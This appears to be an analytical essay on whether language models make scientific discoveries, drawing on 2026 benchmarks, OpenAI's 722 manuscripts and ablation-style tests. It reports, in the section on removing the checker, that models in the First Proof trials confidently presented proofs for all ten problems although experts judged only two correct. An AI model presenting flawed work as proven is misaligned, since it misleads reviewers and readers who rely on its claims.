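If LLMs reliably produced discoveries, the total number of discoveries should be rising, at least in the fields where people use them most. By August 2026 the evidence was mixed. The largest change was in software security. Developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June. They credited 15 of the 36 to AI or to companies that use it. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the count rose from 6 to 39.

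The number of new combinatorics preprints roughly doubled between January and July, but a count of preprints doesn't measure discoveries. Five older lists of important open problems give a stricter measure, because mathematicians chose the problems before AI could influence the selection. In the first eight months of 2026, AI contributed to solving three problems from these lists: the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about sieves in number theory, and half of a problem about infinite groups. That is some sign of acceleration, though three is a small number.

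Progress in algorithms showed no clear acceleration. The public records for seven long-running problems, including data compression, chess programs and the training of small neural networks, kept improving at about their earlier pace. One of the seven is the best proven limit on how fast the number of operations needed to multiply matrices grows with their size. People proved every improvement to this limit, most recently in 2024. The lack of a clear acceleration is surprising, because a computer can measure a program's speed automatically, and developers have reported many AI-written improvements. Companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret, so the public record could understate progress.

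### A test by substitution

Swapping the model inside a fixed scaffold, as safety evaluators can do to trace a dangerous ability, also helps to decide how much of a discovery to credit to the model. A fuller version of the test changes one part of the system at a time and counts the discoveries that survive:

1. Put random variation or a weaker model in the model's place.
2. Take away the automatic checker, so that the system has to decide which of its outputs to stand behind.
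3. Take away the expert, by giving the same problems to a novice or using a generic prompt.

Removing a part can be misleading, though, because a fall to zero shows only that the system needed the part. No AI system could make discoveries without electricity, but that doesn't make electricity the source of the discoveries. Replacing the part with something simpler is more informative, because if the system still makes the discovery, the original part can't have contributed much that the simpler one couldn't. The result also depends on which other parts stay in place, as it did when a harness added more to one model's score than to another's.

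### Replacing the model

Pure chance is easy to rule out. If UNIFORM has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it needs about

$$(10^5)^{100} = 10^{500}$$

attempts to write one particular proof of 100 tokens. Many different proofs might work, but nowhere near enough to close that gap. A checker with unlimited patience therefore isn't what finds the proofs. The model has to narrow the search enormously before a checker is any use.

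A fairer substitute would be random changes to programs that already work. FunSearch could be tested this way because it is an evolutionary search: the LLM writes new versions of the best programs so far, another program scores them, and the best go back into the prompt. A cap set is a set of points, no three in a line, in a grid with three positions along each dimension. FunSearch found one with 512 points in eight dimensions. The grid has $3^8 = 6{,}561$ points, so there are roughly $10^{779}$ ways to choose 512 of them, and choosing at random is hopeless. But doing better than random choice doesn't show that the LLM is better than random mutation of good programs, which is a much stronger baseline. A contributor to Demski's thread noted that later teams had tried other models and scaffolds, and that the 512-point set was hard to reproduce.

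Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor to FunSearch, with ablations, which switch off one component at a time. On two mathematical tasks, results got worse when the system used only a small language model, and also when it kept starting from the same program instead of evolving new ones, so both the model and the search contributed. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni and colleagues (2026) found that much simpler sampling did about as well as elaborate evolutionary systems at improving mathematical bounds. The search space and the hints in the prompt, which human experts design, mattered more than the search method.

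The clearest example of swapping one model for another is in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom chose 68 difficult and interesting conjectures connected with Erdős, all open in August 2026. The benchmark states each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Epoch took 50 of the statements from Google's Formal Conjectures project and had AI write the rest. Five models then got one attempt at each conjecture, with the same scaffold and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The scaffold let them use a command line, algebra software and an offline library of mathematics papers, and delegate work to subagents. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

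A score of 2 against 0 could easily be chance. But Epoch also made further attempts with Astra, and the results suggest that the difference is real:

| Conjecture | Astra's successes | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 74 (disproved) | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| Problem 126 (proved) | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Problem 1 (disproved) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Problem 548 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $363 |
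| Problem 571 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| All the others | 0 of 172 | None |

Take problem 74 and leave out the benchmark run that first singled it out. Astra then succeeded in five out of five attempts, while the other four models failed in one attempt each. If the choice of model made no difference, the chance that all five successes among nine attempts would be Astra's is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{9}{5}} = \frac{1}{126}.$$

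The extra attempts had larger budgets and varied setups, which weakens the comparison, but every success on this problem cost less than $300. The other models also had the scaffold and the checker, so these can't explain the result.

The table is also evidence against the idea that Astra succeeded by trying many times. It succeeded in 14 of its 192 attempts, or about 7 percent. If every attempt on every problem had a 7 percent chance, six successes in six attempts on one problem would be practically impossible. Astra could apparently solve a few of these problems fairly dependably and made no verified progress on most of the rest. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, it has the capability to solve problem 74, since it reliably succeeds when it tries, but not the capability to solve significant Erdős problems in general.

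Weaker models have sometimes matched a stronger one. Astra's ten results in August included a proof that "non-sofic" groups exist, which settled half of the list's problem about infinite groups. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable then proved the same thing in their ordinary chat interfaces. This suggests that neither Astra's weights nor a special research scaffold was necessary. But the people who repeated the result already knew that an AI could solve the problem and that such groups exist. A chat product with web search might also have found parts of the published proof. A cleaner test would give the older models many open problems without revealing which ones Astra had solved, as Epoch did.

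### Removing the checker

In the Epoch runs, the model could submit proofs until one passed the checker. Every failed attempt ended because the money ran out, so no run ended with a false claim of a proof. Without a checker, much depends on whether the model can find its own mistakes.

In February 2026, the First Proof challenge gave AI systems ten research questions whose answers mathematicians had found but not yet published. The organisers' own trials used models such as GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. According to The Sociable, the models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but experts judged only two correct. If a fraction $q$ of a system's claimed proofs are correct, a reviewer has to read $1/q$ of them on average to find a correct one, which means five long arguments when $q = 0.2$. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on such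 problems is hard to establish without expert review.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was a far larger trial of the same kind, with a newer and still unnamed model. The company published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. About 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). It also revised fourteen others. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae, drawing on *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

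The figure of 17 manuscripts out of 722, or 2.4 percent, isn't comparable with eight failures out of ten, because OpenAI chose which results to publish, some of the revisions were minor, and one day is far too short to find the errors in hundreds of research papers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors that may be serious. So the model, or the company's filtering, has probably become much better at telling good proofs from bad ones, but nobody can yet say how much better.

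Models can sometimes recognise a discovery when a calculation can confirm it. The Jacobian conjecture was that if a map given by polynomials has a nonzero constant as its Jacobian determinant, another polynomial map can always undo it. To check a counterexample, one calculates the determinant and finds two inputs with the same output. When Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude about the counterexample two days after it was announced, Claude denied that one existed, since its training data ended earlier. But when a user quoted by minimaxir (2026) gave Claude Code the polynomials, it verified them in seven ways. A long proof can't be checked with such a short calculation. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, a mathematician showed GPT-5.6 Sol one of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and the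 model judged it a serious hallucination, but that judgement may itself be wrong.

A proof checker also can't test whether a result is new or worth having. The newsletter writer mvidmar reports that two mathematicians who read the August proofs complained of uncredited earlier work. Steven Miller recognised an argument from his own 2016 paper in one proof, and Francesco Fournier-Facio found earlier work in the proof about non-sofic groups. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the October manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a Lean proof (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)).

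### Removing the expert

An expert can contribute to a model's work by choosing the problem, steering the model, or picking the right answer. In the Epoch runs, nobody helped the models during an attempt, and a program judged the outcome. Bloom still chose the problems, and he had an unusually good sense of which ones matter.

People without expert training have reportedly used AI models to get results too. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* credits Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur mathematician, with a proof of another Erdős problem that he obtained with an AI model. Anthropic says that engineers without formal security training asked Claude Mythos Preview to find serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a working exploit by morning. These are selected successes, but they are enough to show that steering a model doesn't always require an expert.

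The Jacobian counterexample is harder to assess. In *The tool is not the author*, the blogger poppastring credits Alpöge, who has a doctorate in number theory from Princeton and was already working at Anthropic when he ran the search. His training is a good reason to suspect that he asked the right questions, but it isn't evidence of what he typed, which could be anything from detailed guidance to one sentence. Anyone could test whether the model needed expert guidance by giving it the conjecture alone many times, ideally using a copy trained before the answer became public.

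OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model behind the October manuscripts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, but did not publish the prompts. If each of the 372 groups answers one of those problems, the success rate is about 9 percent. This estimate is rough because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, and a group may cover several problems. Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures as well. Some of the questions are very specific or go against expert opinion, and several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. They suspect that the model posed these questions itself, which would mean that it also chose some of the problems. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this.

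A company can also get an unintended hint about a problem. OpenAI spent millions of dollars of computing on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward for each, but began only after it heard that Anthropic had already solved at least one (Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*). A company that knows a solution exists can better decide where to spend its money. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas on Navier–Stokes, which the company denies. If they are right, the human contribution was large even though nobody steered the model.

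The same question applies to a discovery in biology. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times. To find out what Claude added, someone would have to run it again without those findings and ask biologists who didn't know the answer to judge its proposals.

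One experiment did have agents work without an expert in a field that has no automatic checker. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly, so the failure wasn't limited to one company's model. Two papers are too few for a success rate, and a researcher who has already answered a question may be a harsh judge of a different answer.

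The table shows how far anyone has carried out the test in each case.

| Case | Another model | No automatic checker | No expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Other models tried, with mixed success | Not possible, since the search needs scores | Experts set up the search |
| AlphaEvolve | A small model did worse | Not possible, for the same reason | Experts set up the search |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Four other models solved nothing | Not reported | No help during the run |
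| Unit distance | No controlled comparison | The proof was in prose, and mathematicians checked it | Reportedly only the problem statement |
| Non-sofic groups | Two older models succeeded afterwards | Not reported | Unclear |
| Jacobian conjecture | No controlled comparison | A short calculation is enough | Not tested |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | No controlled comparison | Most main results had no Lean proof, and errors soon appeared | Prompts not published |
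| Enzyme system | No controlled comparison | There is no such checker | Disputed |

Most of the gaps are in the cases that made the news. Only OpenAI can run the model that wrote the 722 manuscripts, so outsiders can check its proofs but can't repeat the experiment.

### Search and insight

A sceptic can accept all the proofs and still deny that a language model discovered anything. The argument runs roughly like this:

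1. To make a discovery, someone has to see that an idea is right and that it matters.
2. In these systems, a checker or a mathematician establishes that the idea is right, and people decide that it matters.
3. The model only supplies candidates, and most of them are wrong.
4. So the discovery belongs to the people, or to the system as a whole, but not to the model.

The history of the unit distance problem gives this view some support. MAA's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem* notes that the model used ideas mathematicians had already explored. It started from the assumption that Erdős was wrong and kept applying known methods until one worked. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, also stresses stamina in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, describing AIs that "can play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians".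 Several experts added that a proof of the conjecture would have been mathematically richer than a counterexample. A proof often needs a new concept that explains why something must be true, whereas a counterexample can come from a long and lucky construction.

The opposing view is that human researchers also search by trial and error. A contributor to Demski's thread described a mathematician who wants to generalise a result, thinks of five half-baked ideas, rejects four as trivial or wrong, and finds that the fifth doesn't work either but has produced an interesting trick. Scientists also depend on instruments they couldn't build, colleagues who find their mistakes and referees who decide whether a result matters, but nobody credits the referees with the discovery. By the same standard, a model that finds a proof after many failures should get at least part of the credit. According to the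 MAA article, a graduate student who had found the same counterexample would now be a celebrity.

The contributor also warned against giving humans all the credit until a model can do every part of the work alone. If people did this, automating the last part would look like a sudden leap from no insight to complete insight, even though the model had been taking over the work for years.

The sceptic's third premise is the weakest, at least for mathematics. "Only supplies candidates" poorly describes a process that finds a correct proof among $10^{500}$ strings, and Astra needed very few attempts on problems 74 and 126. The second premise is stronger. Human mathematicians discard most of their bad ideas before a referee sees them, while the models in the First Proof trials presented every attempt with the same confidence. But this difference is one of degree, and it shrinks if a model checks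 its own work with Lean, much as a mathematician uses a computer.

It is less clear how a model would learn to judge importance. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can't teach this directly, because a program can check a proof but not whether a new definition will still be useful in twenty years. Training on proofs might teach some of this judgment indirectly, since solving hard problems requires inventing useful intermediate questions. But training a model on such problems doesn't guarantee that it will learn to solve them. A record of which concepts mathematicians adopted from AI papers would be good evidence, but it will take years to collect.

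### Which denials have failed

The claim that LLMs have never produced a new scientific result is false if "LLM" includes systems built around one. The unit distance result is enough to refute it, and Epoch's two benchmark solutions are better documented. Those two solutions also refute the claim that such systems need an expert's guidance during the work to solve significant open problems, since the scaffold is public and nobody helped.

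The same results don't refute every claim that the network alone can't make discoveries. OpenAI hasn't described what scaffolding, if any, its model had in the unit distance run, and Epoch's agent had tools, memory and subagents. The proofs about non-sofic groups are stronger evidence because they were produced in plain chat, but the earlier announcement had already revealed the answer. No published experiment shows a base model making a discovery, so the claim that pretraining alone isn't enough hasn't been refuted, though few people have tried to test it.

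Whether LLMs make discoveries *reliably* depends on the problems and on what the models are compared with. At $300 a problem, Astra solved 3 percent of Bloom's list, and Epoch spent over $220,000 to reach five solutions, or $44,000 each. That isn't reliable in any ordinary sense. But mathematicians had left all of these problems unsolved, many for decades, and a professional who picked one at random and worked on it for three days would almost certainly fail too. The 3 percent that a sceptic might cite also comes from only one model with a small budget. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's October release.

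Outside mathematics and software, the claim that "LLMs cannot carry out a research project from the question to a result that experts accept" has held up better. It fits the two cases in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, and the enzyme dispute doesn't clearly count against it. Physics is a partial exception. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes a project with physicists from several universities in which GPT-5.2 conjectured a formula for how certain particles scatter and an internal OpenAI model proved it. The formula was new, but it could be proved on paper. A laboratory scientist has to wait for cells to grow or a reaction to finish, so they can't test 4,000 ideas in a month.
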